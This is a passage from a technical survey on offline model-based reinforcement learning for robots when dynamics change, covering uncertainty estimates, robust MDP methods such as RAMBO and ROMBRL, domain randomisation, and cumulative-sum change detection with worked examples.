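The earlier robot, which falls with probability 0.01 per step, reaches the last figure. If it falls only when the floor is wet, it loses 49.75 points on a wet floor even if its model of the dry floor is perfect.

MOPO's guarantee relative to other policies weakens by twice as much, because the change loosens both the bound on the learned policy's return and the bound on the competitor's. In the earlier example, a competitor with a return of 90 and an average error estimate of 0.001 gave a guarantee of 70.2. If that competitor still has a return of 90 after a change with $D = 0.001$, the guarantee falls to 50.4.

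A local change causes a smaller loss than the same change everywhere. If $D(s,a)$ varies, the loss depends on the average of $D$ along the policy's rollouts in the model. For example, if $D = 0.1$ in a patch where the robot spends 2% of its discounted time, the loss is up to 19.8 points, the same as for a change of 0.002 everywhere.

Total variation is again too crude for deterministic systems. If the value differs by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, and the environment change moves each next state by at most $d$, the loss is at most $\gamma L d/(1-\gamma)$. For example, suppose a force of 10 N drives a 10 kg cart, and the cart then takes on a 2 kg load. Its acceleration falls from 1 to 0.83 m/s², so after a 20-millisecond step it is 0.0033 m/s slower than the model predicts. If the value differs by up to 100 points per metre per second, $\gamma = 0.99$, and we ignore the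 small difference in position, the loss is at most about 33 points.

A safety proof instead needs wider predicted sets. If the change shifts the unknown function by at most $d$, SafeMPC's confidence width must grow from $\beta\sigma$ to $\beta\sigma + d$. In the earlier cart example, the predicted radius grew from 4 cm to 14.6 cm over three steps. If the floor may add up to 5 cm of slip per step, and the slip varies no faster with position than before, the radii become 9, 19.8 and 32.8 cm, so the plan must end within 17.2 cm of the origin instead of 35.4 cm. A planner without this correction keeps using the smaller sets, and the cart may leave them on the first step.

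All these corrections require a value for $D$ or $d$, which the old log can't supply. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) points out that MOPO's condition becomes too restrictive when the data come from different dynamics, because more of the same data doesn't reduce the error. In the formulas above, more data from the old environment can bring $u$ close to zero but doesn't change $D$. *DARA* instead fits a second model to a small log from the new environment. It then bounds the error by the distance between the two models plus the second model's own error, both of which can be estimated to some extent.

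### Why the uncertainty estimate may not rise

When measurements from the new environment arrive, the uncertainty estimate of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters shrinks rather than grows, because the variance formula does not depend on the measured values.

Suppose that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior variance is 1, and the log contains 20 readings at one input, all equal to 1.0. The prediction there is very close to 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.022. The environment then changes so that the correct value is 0.5, and five new readings at the same input all give 0.5. With $n$ readings, the formulas for the mean and variance reduce to

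$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{n + 0.01}, \qquad v = \frac{0.01}{n+0.01}.$$

For all 25 readings, the mean is $22.5/25.01 = 0.90$ and the standard deviation is 0.020. The prediction is now 20 standard deviations from the true value of 0.5. Even a conservative $\beta$ of 8 gives an interval from 0.74 to 1.06, which excludes the true value. Bringing the error down to two standard deviations would take about 2,480 new readings at this one input.

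The measurements show the change clearly. The first reading of 0.5 is almost five standard deviations from its predicted value, with noise included in the standard deviation. A method can use this mismatch to detect a change only if it compares predictions with outcomes, because the variance alone doesn't measure the mismatch.

Refitting the hyperparameters helps only a little. The 25 readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their mean, so refitting would probably account for the change by doubling the noise estimate. The standard deviation of the predicted mean would rise to about 0.04, and the prediction would still be ten standard deviations from the truth.

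Ensembles have a similar problem. Without retraining, the networks are fixed functions, so their disagreement at a familiar input does not change when the system does. If they are retrained on the combined data, each network minimises its average error over the same readings, and all their predictions settle near 0.90. Training each network on its own resample of the 25 readings would spread the predictions by about 0.04, which gives the same false confidence as the refitted Gaussian process. If the networks also predicted a standard deviation, it would rise to about 0.2. MOPO's penalty would increase with it, although the cause is a change in the system rather than randomness.

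The imbalance between old and new data is usually much greater than 20 to 5. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning studies how to train on a large log from one system, the *source*, for use in another, the *target*, with different dynamics. Its standard benchmark provides up to 200 times as much source data as target data. At 200 to 1, the example would have 1,000 old readings and five new ones, and the mean would be 0.998. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly explain in *MOBODY* that a model trained on the combined data mostly reproduces the source dynamics, because most of the transitions come from the source.

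### Kinds of change and what notices them

A method can detect a change only if the change alters the model's inputs. The table covers the case where the model and its uncertainty estimate stay fixed after the data are recorded.

| Change | Example | Ensemble disagreement or Gaussian process variance | Density of the logged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting states | The robot starts on its side | Usually high, if the log has no such starts | Low |
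| Altered dynamics at familiar inputs | A heavier battery | Stays low | Stays high |
| A change that leads to unfamiliar states | A lame leg tips the robot over | Usually rises, perhaps too late | Falls, perhaps too late |
| Hidden variable | A load swinging under a drone | Stays low unless the visible state becomes unusual | Same |
| Sensor fault | A speed sensor reads too low | Depends on whether the false reading looks familiar | Same |
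| Adversary | Pushes timed to do the most harm | Can stay low | Can stay high |

A change in starting states is the mildest case, because the model's predictions are as accurate as before but are needed in different states. MOReL's bound already includes a term for this, $2r_{\max}\delta_0/(1-\gamma)$. If returns range from −100 to 100 and 10% of starts are of a new kind, the term equals 20. It grows linearly with the horizon, whereas the term for altered dynamics grows quadratically.

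The hardest case for the methods in this field is when the dynamics change at inputs the data already covers. Liu and colleagues show this with a simple map, recording most of the data in an open space and then putting an obstacle in the target environment. A policy trained on the combined data without a correction did not adapt to the obstacle. The source data already covered the positions and movements near the obstacle, so staying close to the data offered no protection.

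Many changes begin at familiar inputs and lead to unfamiliar ones. A robot with a heavier battery may trot normally for a while, then lean further than it ever did in the log. At that point disagreement should rise and density should fall, but this helps only if the system checks them at run time and the robot can still recover. MOPO and MOReL use their uncertainty estimates only during training, and MOReL's HALT state does not exist on the real robot. A planner or safety filter evaluates its constraint at run time, so it may be able to react.

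Hidden variables make the same visible state lead to different outcomes. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) gives the examples of weight transfer during braking, tyre deformation and the position of a load hanging from a drone by a rope. If the hidden variable had only one value during recording, a new value has the same effect as altered dynamics. If the log contains two values but doesn't show which one applied to each run, the model learns a mixture. For example, if half the runs are loaded with an outcome of 0.5 and half are unloaded with an outcome of 1.0, every network in an ensemble would predict 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The networks would agree, but their mean prediction would be wrong for both loaded and unloaded runs. Kang and colleagues extend their density guarantee to incomplete observations, but they add an error term for how much the controller's observations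 vary in the same underlying state.

A sensor fault gives the controller false information about the state without changing the dynamics. Suppose a speed sensor sticks at 0.5 m/s while the robot is trotting at 1 m/s. If the log contains plenty of trotting at 0.5 m/s, the reported state looks ordinary, and the controller may respond by speeding up. A fault that sets every joint reading to zero in mid-stride is much easier to notice, because the log contains nothing like it. SafeMPC's proof doesn't cover either fault, since it assumes the controller knows the state exactly.

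An adversary can choose the most damaging change within its power, so good average performance under random disturbances is weak evidence of safety against it. The bound in terms of $D$ holds for the worst case, so it covers an adversary that can alter each transition by at most $D$. Disagreement and density do not protect against such an adversary, because it can act while all the inputs still look normal.

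### Tests with altered mass and damping

In *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained MOPO on the mixed HalfCheetah log and ran the policy, without retraining, on robots with altered mass and damping. They varied each quantity from 0.25 to 1.75 times its original value, in 49 combinations. On the unchanged robot, the policy earned about 6,400, matching the return that Yu and colleagues had reported. Its average return over all the combinations was 3,447. In the worst ones it often earned less than 1,000, which indicates that the robot was failing to run. A few changes slightly improved the return, including reducing the mass to 0.75 times the original.

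Changes in body structure also reduced performance. On Ant, MOPO averaged 1,634 with altered mass and damping, 1,370 with one crippled leg, and 700 with two. In one recorded comparison, the policy that ran well on the normal Ant flipped the crippled one over.

Ball and colleagues also changed the HalfCheetah mid-run, cutting its mass to 75% and its damping to 50% of their original values after 500 steps. MOPO's policy kept applying the same forces, so the lighter robot fell forward and the reward dropped sharply. A policy that could adapt eventually earned more than it had before the change, so the task itself had not become harder.

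Liu and colleagues tested whether data from a robot with a different mass can replace missing data from the target robot. The table averages their scores over eight logs for Hopper and Walker2d. BCQ is a model-free method that keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

| Training data | MOPO | BCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full log from the target robot | 30.7 | 42.5 |
| A tenth of that log | 3.6 | 23.6 |
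| A tenth of that log plus a full log from robots with different mass | 3.9 | 33.0 |

The additional log increased the data tenfold, but it came from the wrong dynamics. It recovered about half of BCQ's lost score and barely improved MOPO's. MOPO's score fell sharply mainly because the target log was smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harm from the change in mass.

More recent work confirms the effect of mass in manipulation. *IMPACT* (2026) found in simulation that a standard policy succeeded less often as objects became heavier than those in its training data. *GEM* (2026) scaled the body masses of simulated robots without retraining, and the scores of all methods, including behaviour cloning, fell to nearly zero on a set of maze tasks. The paper does not count this as a failure of the algorithms. The maze tasks give a reward only for reaching the goal, so a robot that nearly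 arrives gets the same score as one that falls over at the start.

### Gravity, friction and damaged joints

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for off-dynamics learning. It scales friction or gravity to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the original, restricts joint movement to imitate damage, or changes the size of body parts. For a simulated hand, the hardest setting leaves the thumb and index finger an eighth of their normal range of movement. The offline version provides only 5,000 transitions from the target environment for the locomotion and hand tasks, because existing methods can learn well from target data alone if they have enough of it. In the first large comparison, no method was best across all kinds of change. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same levels of friction and gravity.

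Guo and colleagues trained several methods on a million source transitions and the 5,000 from the changed environment. Performance on Walker2d fell unevenly. Neither MOPO nor IQL, a model-free offline method, adjusts for the change. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert trained in the changed environment, so a low score does not simply mean that the task became harder.

| Change | MOPO | IQL |
|---|---|---|
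| Gravity × 0.1 | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Gravity × 0.5 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| Gravity × 2 | 28.8 | 25.7 |
| Gravity × 5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Friction × 0.1 | 28.0 | 5.7 |
| Friction × 0.5 | 60.8 | 66.3 |
| Friction × 2 | 68.4 | 65.4 |
| Friction × 5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Both methods performed fairly well with half or double the friction but failed almost completely at five times the original. But a larger physical change does not always do more harm. On HalfCheetah, MOPO scored 21.9 with doubled gravity and 57.8 with gravity five times as strong. These scores probably understate the damage to a policy trained without any data from the new environment, because all the methods trained on a little of it. They also reflect MOPO's general weakness on medium-quality logs, which was apparent even without a change.

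*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) added further changes to the environment at test time. IGDF and OTDF, two earlier methods that learn from source and target data together, lost more than half their score under the mildest restriction of the joints. The paper's own method, DROCO, fell from 67.4 to 54.4. Training for one known change therefore does not necessarily prepare a policy for a different one.

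### Adversarial disturbances

The same study also simulated an adversary that replaces each next state with the nearby state that has the lowest learned value. At the largest disturbance, DROCO lost 37.9% of its score, OTDF 73.6% and IGDF 84.0%.

*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) disturbed the actions instead, much as a faulty motor would. In one test, the return of TD3+BC, a model-free offline method, fell from 3,597 without a disturbance to 2,027 with random disturbances and 424 with adversarial ones. In another, it fell from 11,713 to 9,034 and 1,227, a loss of less than a quarter with random disturbances and almost 90% with adversarial ones. Policies trained online were less vulnerable to adversarial disturbances, and the study attributes the difference mainly to offline training itself. One possible reason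 is that logs often contain few failures.

### Learned models in predictive control

Replanning from measured states limits the harm from a wrong model but doesn't correct the model. *ARCADE* (2025) tested this with a small drone that carried a swinging load and then dropped it. MPC with a fixed model was biased even before the drop because the model ignored the swinging, and its height error persisted afterwards. MPC with a Gaussian process also had lasting errors after the drop. *ARCADE* attributes these to the Gaussian process adapting slowly from the few new measurements and to this version of the controller not using the predicted uncertainty. Using the uncertainty might not have solved the problem, because old measurements can keep the predicted variance low.

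*Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) presents a controller that updates its model at every cycle, learning a correction to the dynamics while a simulated four-legged robot walks. Even with these updates, the robot could fail when it carried 8 kg over ground with changing friction. The paper also describes sudden errors when a foot lands in an unexpected place. A correction learned from earlier steps may come too late for these errors.

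## Training for a range of environments

Instead of correcting the model during operation, designers can prepare the policy beforehand, by training it for a range of environments. The strictest version of this idea chooses a set $\mathcal P$ of plausible dynamics and maximises the return in the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\,\eta_P(\pi).$$

A decision problem with a set of possible dynamics is a *robust Markov decision process*. If the set contains the real dynamics, a policy's worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on its real return, but this is not guaranteed otherwise.

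### One robust backup by hand

An ordinary value update uses the expected value of the next state. The *robust backup* uses the lowest expected value that any dynamics in the set allow:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s').$$

Take the earlier robot that earns 1 per step until it falls, with probability 0.01 at each step. At a discount of 0.99, being upright is worth 50.25 and lying on the floor is worth 0. Let the set contain every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1. The worst of these moves as much probability as it can from the better state to the worse one, which raises the probability of a fall to 0.11:

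$$\text{ordinary: } 1 + 0.99\,(0.99 \times 50.25) = 50.25, \qquad \text{robust: } 1 + 0.99\,(0.89 \times 50.25) = 45.28.$$

One backup lowers the value by about five points. The next backup starts from that lower value and gives 40.89, and the sequence converges to $1/(1-0.99\times0.89) = 8.41$. Even a radius of 0.1 includes a model in which the robot falls after nine steps on average.

This procedure requires a *rectangular* set, in which an adversary picks the worst dynamics independently for each state and action (*The Geometry of Robust Value Functions*, 2022). The problem is NP-hard for general sets, according to *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022), so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

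Many real changes are not rectangular. Suppose a drone passes a wall on its left and then a wall on its right, in a steady crosswind of unknown direction. It can crash only at the wall the wind blows towards, with probability 0.2, so it survives with probability 0.8 whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set also includes winds that reverse between the walls, which lowers the worst-case survival probability to 0.64. SafeMPC's ellipsoids are too wide for a similar reason.

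### Ignorance and change

A designer may need to train for a set of possible dynamics because the log is too short or narrow to identify the recorded dynamics, or because the dynamics may change after the data is collected. More data shrinks the set in the first case, but it doesn't limit how the machine may change later.

Suppose the robot falls in 1% of recorded steps. A 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.4% to 1.6% with 1,000 steps, and from 0.94% to 1.06% with 100,000 steps. If worn feet later raise the probability to 1.5%, the first interval happens to include the new value, but the second does not. The radius must be at least the possible estimation error plus the largest expected change to cover both.

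Sets built from ensembles have the same problem. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) describes them as capturing uncertainty from limited coverage, so a change at well-covered inputs can fall outside them.

### RAMBO: a model trained against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned the worst-case problem into a practical offline algorithm. Their set, which comes from earlier theoretical work by Uehara and Sun, contains every model $T'$ that stays close to the fitted model $\hat T$ on average over the log $\mathcal D$:

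$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\hat T(s,a),\,T'(s,a)\big)^2\Big] \le \xi.$$

RAMBO approximates the search for the worst model by training the model and the policy in turn:

1. Fit an ensemble to the log by maximum likelihood.
2. Simulate short rollouts from recorded states and update the policy to increase its return.
3. Update the model to reduce $\lambda V - \log T'(s'\mid s,a)$, where $V$ is the policy's value in the model and the log-likelihood is an average over recorded transitions.
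4. Return to stage 2.

RAMBO's value term makes next states less likely if they are better than the policy's value function predicted, and more likely if they are worse. The likelihood term counteracts this on recorded transitions, so the model becomes pessimistic mainly where data are missing, without a separate uncertainty estimate.

On 12 D4RL datasets, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL, the best earlier method in the comparison. Without the adversarial updates, the average fell to 57.9. Rigter's group picked the best of three settings for each dataset by running the policies in the simulator, but choosing settings using only the learned values still gave an average of 65.5. RAMBO and the other model-based methods did poorly on maze navigation.

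These tests used the environment in which the data was recorded, so they show how well a policy copes with limited data, not with changes in the environment. RAMBO's set of models is poorly suited to many such changes because it allows the least variation on recorded transitions, which a heavier battery, for example, would alter.

Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve this. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, point out that RAMBO usually sets $\lambda$ to only 0.0003. On one HalfCheetah dataset, a $\lambda$ of 0.005 made no clear difference to the learned values, 0.05 made them extremely negative, and 0.1 caused training to collapse.

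The replacement, ROMI, trains the model to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest value within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state. Training stayed stable for values of $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10, and larger values gave lower value estimates, as intended. ROMI averaged 79.5 on D4RL, compared with 67.0 for RAMBO. These tests again did not change the environment.

A radius in units of state is easier to relate to a physical change than RAMBO's weight is. Qiao and colleagues derive ROMI's rule from a set based on the Wasserstein distance, which limits the *average* distance that outcomes move, but the rule itself limits the distance for each outcome. An average limit of 2 cm would let an adversary move half the outcomes 4 cm, over the edge of a step, if the rest stayed in place, while ROMI would consider only moves of up to 2 cm. ROMI is therefore less pessimistic than the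 printed equality implies.

### Policy-driven world model adaptation

RAMBO treats the model as fixed while it updates the policy, although the model will respond to that update. Chen, Venugopal and Schneider (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, include the response. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters of the worst model for that policy, and $J$ the return. The full gradient is

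$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}.$$

RAMBO uses only the term $\partial J/\partial\theta$. The new method, ROMBRL, also approximates the other term, so that the policy avoids updates that a small change in the model could make harmful. This setup is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses while anticipating a follower's best response.

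ROMBRL's set limits the KL divergence from the fitted model to the alternative, averaged over the log, to at most $\epsilon$. If the set contains the true dynamics, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\epsilon + \text{terms that shrink with more data}},$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the log covers the comparison policy. With a discount of 0.99 and $C=1$, a guarantee within 10 points out of 100 requires an $\epsilon$ of at most $2.5\times10^{-7}$. Covering the rise in falls from 1% to 1.5% at every step would take an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00096, and the bound would then be 619 points. The theorem supports the method's form but can't certify a policy against even this small change.

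Chen and colleagues also calculate how large $\epsilon$ must be for the set to contain the recorded dynamics. Their result for continuous systems needs many recordings of each state and action, which robot logs rarely contain.

The tests added random noise to every state change, with a standard deviation of 5% of that change. Besides D4RL, they included three tasks in controlling a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The controller had to make the plasma's pressure, density or rotation follow a target. CQL and EDAC in the table are model-free offline methods.

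| Method | D4RL with noise (average score) | Tokamak with noise (average tracking error) |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 77.7 | 47.1 |
| MOBILE | 70.7 | 155.5 |
| CQL | 60.7 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | 55.8 | 167.6 |
| COMBO | 55.5 | 73.6 |
| EDAC | 53.7 | 90.4 |

ROMBRL came first on seven of the 12 D4RL datasets and second on the rest. RAMBO did badly on some of them. It scored 13.7 on the medium Walker2d dataset, where Rigter's group had reported 86.9 without noise. Differences between the implementations may explain part of that gap.

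The tokamak tests used a simulator learned from a real machine's data, both to generate the log and to test the policies. The noise also averages out over time, unlike the effect of a heavier battery or a worn motor. The results are good evidence that ROMBRL resists small random disturbances, but they do not show how it copes with a lasting change.

### Distributionally robust learning and the coverage it needs

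*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) handles uncertainty from limited data separately from possible changes in the environment. To allow for change, its algorithm applies the robust backup over a set of transition models whose radius is fixed regardless of the amount of data. It then accounts for limited data by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as the log contains more examples of a given state and action.

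For a problem with $S$ states, the number of transitions that guarantees a robust return within $e$ of the best possible grows as

$$\frac{S\,C_{\text{rob}}}{P_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\rho^2 e^2},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Here $\rho$ is the radius in KL divergence, $P_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability that the best robust policy meets in the recorded environment, and $C_{\text{rob}}$ measures coverage. With 1,000 states, $C_{\text{rob}}=1$, $P_{\min}=0.01$, a discount of 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and an accuracy of 10 points, this comes to $10^{13}$ transitions, or over 6,000 years of recording at 50 steps per second. The formula is useful for seeing what makes the problem harder, but not for planning data collection. Its growth at small radii probably reflects the proof technique, since the problem becomes ordinary offline learning as the radius approaches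 zero.

The coverage condition requires the log to cover the states that the best robust policy would visit under *every* model in the set. If the set allows frequent slips, the log needs enough examples of what happens after a slip, even if slips were rare during recording. ANYmal D's log of safe walking would not meet this condition. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the theory to general function approximation with a similar coverage condition.

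The choice of distance also determines which changes the set can include. Shi and Chi put the alternative distribution first in the KL divergence, which makes the divergence infinite if the alternative includes an outcome that the fitted model rules out. If the fitted model rules out falls, for example, a set of any radius excludes them too. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) likewise describes its chi-square set as reweighting outcomes already present. Total variation allows new outcomes, and so does KL divergence with the fitted model first, as in ROMBRL. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) gives guarantees for total variation sets when the dynamics are linear in known features.

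### Choosing the set and paying for it

The most direct way to choose the set's size is to use engineering limits. If a cart may carry up to 2 kg, a physical model can predict the next state for loads from 0 to 2 kg. The largest difference from the unloaded prediction is the allowance for change, which was 0.0033 m/s per step for the earlier 10 kg cart. The designer then adds the learned model's error, measured on held-out trajectories.

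A designer can also set the range of training environments from logs of several conditions. This involves fitting a model to each condition, measuring how far each model lies from a central one, and using the largest distance as the limit of the range. With nine conditions that arise independently from the same source, a new condition will fall outside this limit about one time in ten. Reducing that to one in 20 takes 19 conditions. Nine recordings from the same dry floor count as one condition, because they contain no information about variation between floors.

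Training for a larger set of environments usually lowers the return in the ordinary one. Suppose a robot has a fast gait that earns a reward of 1 per step and a slow gait that earns 0.5. With the fast gait, the robot falls with probability 0.01 per step on a dry floor and 0.05 on a wet one. With the slow gait, these probabilities are 0.002 and 0.01. At a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are as follows.

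| Gait | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50.3 | 16.8 |
| Slow | 41.7 | 25.1 |

Worst-case training selects the slow gait, which scores 8.5 points lower on the dry floor and 8.3 points higher on the wet one. If the floor is wet only one day a year, the slow gait is the worse choice, unless a fall does damage that the reward doesn't include.

ROMI's radius has to be set before training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) instead adds robustness to a finished policy. At run time, a planner improves on the policy's actions by testing them in rollouts where an adversary alters the learned model within a bounded set. The networks need no further training, but the planner has to search for the worst case while the machine runs.

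### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* trains one policy in many simulated environments, with mass, friction or motor strength drawn at random for each run. It usually maximises the average return instead of the worst. If 20% of training runs use the wet floor, the fast gait averages 43.6 and the slow one 38.4, so the policy will learn the fast gait and do badly in the wet. The probabilities of the environments matter as well as their range, yet *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, remarks that researchers rarely discuss these details.

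In the broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 algorithms under 220 altered conditions. A version of domain randomisation performed best in the tests of altered dynamics, although its training for the walking and hopping robots had varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10%. Scores for both robust and standard methods fell as the changes grew, and the robust group's lead shrank from 10.3 points for the smallest changes to 5.1 for the largest.

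Online methods that trained in perturbed simulators gained 6.6 points over the algorithms they were built on, while three offline methods that generate data with learned models gained only 2.5, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 4.9. One of the three adapts ROMBRL but sets the weight on the model's response to zero, so the benchmark doesn't test ROMBRL's main idea. *RobustRLlib* suggests that fixed datasets may cover too few of the tested changes.

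A policy can also earn a high return while behaving unsafely. In a simulated drawer-opening task, domain randomisation matched the performance of SPiDR, which adds a penalty for disagreement between predictions under different sampled dynamics. SPiDR stayed within the permitted level of joint-limit violations in 84% of episodes, while plain domain randomisation exceeded it in every episode.

Someone who has only logged data may have no simulator to randomise. Ball and colleagues instead randomise the learned model, applying simple transformations to imitate changes in the robot's physical properties. The policy receives the current transformation as an input during training. At test time, the method estimates which transformation best matches the new environment. Across more than 100 altered settings, it often succeeded where the unadapted policy failed. The method can prepare a robot only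 for changes that resemble the transformations.

### Inferring the dynamics from recent history

A policy that recognised whether the floor was wet or dry could choose the slow or fast gait accordingly. Bayes-adaptive training similarly uses memory to adapt when the log is too limited to identify the dynamics. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, policies trained in randomised simulators can transfer to the real world without real samples, and emphasises the value of memory.

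Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a simple example of why memory helps. The state follows

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t,$$

where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1 and the controller doesn't know which. A controller $u_t = k x_t$ is stable only if $|a+k|<1$. That requires $k$ to lie between −2.1 and −0.1 in one case and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the other, so no single $k$ works. But $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$ stabilises both systems. It works without identifying $a$, because two steps of the uncontrolled system multiply the state by $a^2$, which is positive either way.

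The controller in this example is stable only while $|a|$ is below 1.21. At $|a| = 1.3$, deviations eventually grow by 11% per step, even though the controller has the same memory.

Rapid motor adaptation, a common method for legged robots, compresses recent joint and body measurements into a summary of the current conditions. *LocoFormer* (2025) notes that earlier controllers of this kind hold only a few hundred milliseconds of history. Its transformer policy trains on many robot bodies with extreme randomisation and can use history from previous trials. When it was tested with twice the randomisation used in training, its behaviour kept improving over several seconds. This is the best evidence here that adaptation can work somewhat outside the training range.

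Adapting over seconds or repeated trials doesn't help much if the robot falls on its first step. The history must also contain a usable sign of the change, such as a small slip before a fall. A policy trained on a log from a single condition can't learn to distinguish between conditions, so the variation has to come from other recordings, a simulator or a randomised model. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) addresses changes outside the training range by transferring knowledge of the dynamics from simulation to the new condition, then using it to improve the existing policy.

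## Detecting a change during operation and recovering

A policy trained for a range of environments can still meet a change outside that range, such as a failing motor or a load that nobody planned for. The running system then has to detect the change from its own measurements and respond in time. A full procedure has seven steps:

1. After each action, record the *residual*, which is the measured next state minus the predicted one.
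2. Divide the residual by the standard deviation that the model predicted for that measurement, including sensor noise.
3. Test whether these standardised residuals have shifted or spread.
4. If the test raises an alarm, switch to a fallback controller.
5. Collect new data under the fallback controller.
6. Update the model and check it on new trajectories.
7. Return to the normal controller, with the test still running.

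Residuals compare predictions with outcomes, so they can reveal a change at familiar inputs even when the predicted variance stays low.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) monitors the residuals of both the robot's observations and its reward. Reward residuals can be sparse or late, while observation residuals don't show whether a change affects the task.

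### A cumulative-sum test

Many changes are too small to stand out in a single residual. A *cumulative-sum test* adds up the evidence over time. Let $y_t$ be the standardised residual, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while the model is correct. The test keeps two sums, one for each direction, and starts both at zero:

$$C^+_t = \max(0,\; C^+_{t-1} + y_t - 0.5), \qquad C^-_t = \max(0,\; C^-_{t-1} - y_t - 0.5).$$

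The detector raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the *threshold* of 5. While the model is correct, the *allowance* of 0.5 keeps pulling both sums back to zero. If the mean residual rises by one standard deviation, the upper sum gains 0.5 per step on average, so it reaches 5 in about ten steps.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the exact average as 10.38 steps. In its worked example, the mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. No single reading is more than three standard deviations from the old mean, but the upper sum rises from 1.59 to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and then 5.91, which triggers the alarm on the fifth reading after the change.

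With no change at all, the same test gives a false alarm every 465 steps on average. That may suit a factory that takes a few measurements a day, but a robot running at 50 steps per second would stop every 9.3 seconds. A higher threshold is therefore essential. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a standard approximation for the average time until one of the two sums raises an alarm:

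$$\frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

where $k$ is the allowance and $h$ the threshold. Running both sums halves the time between false alarms. Replacing $k$ with $k$ minus the shift gives the detection delay. For an allowance of 0.5 and 50 steps per second, the results are as follows.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Steps to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Steps to detect a shift of 0.5 |
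|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 seconds | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 9.3 seconds | 10 | 38 |
| 10.9 | About an hour | 22 | 146 |
| 14.1 | About a day | 29 | 233 |

Reducing false alarms from one every nine seconds to one a day adds only 19 steps, or about 0.4 seconds, to the detection delay for the larger shift. Small shifts take longer to detect. An allowance of half the expected shift gives the shortest average delay for a given false-alarm rate, so the best allowance for detecting shifts of 0.5 is 0.25.

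A rule that reacts to any single residual beyond three standard deviations takes 44 steps on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It detects a shift of three standard deviations in 2.0 steps on average, while the cumulative sum with a threshold of 5 takes 2.6. Running both tests covers small and large shifts. A loose joint may cause larger errors in both directions without shifting the mean, and a sum of squared residuals detects this better. To detect a doubling of the standard deviation, the amount added to this sum at each step should be $y_t^2 - 1.85$.

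### Why the false-alarm rate may be wrong

The table's values are calculated assuming that residuals are independent and that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct. Neither assumption is likely to hold on a robot. Bourazas shows that a test designed to give one false alarm every 200 steps gives one every 38 steps if each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one. The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model to residuals from normal operation, then apply the test to that model's prediction errors.

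Doubling the standard deviation of the residuals cuts the same test's interval between alarms from 200 steps to about 15. Underestimating the model's uncertainty by half has the same effect. The released ANYmal D model, whose disagreement was much too small, would therefore trigger alarms constantly unless its uncertainty was rescaled first.

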